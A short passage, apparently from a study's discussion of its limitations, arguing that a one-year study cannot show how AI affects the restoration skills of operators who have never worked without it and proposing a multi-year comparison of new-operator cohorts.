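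A one-year study is too short to show how AI affects the restoration skills of operators who have never worked without it. Researchers should follow new operators as a separate group until they have qualified and worked for several years, and compare them with new operators at companies that introduced AI later.
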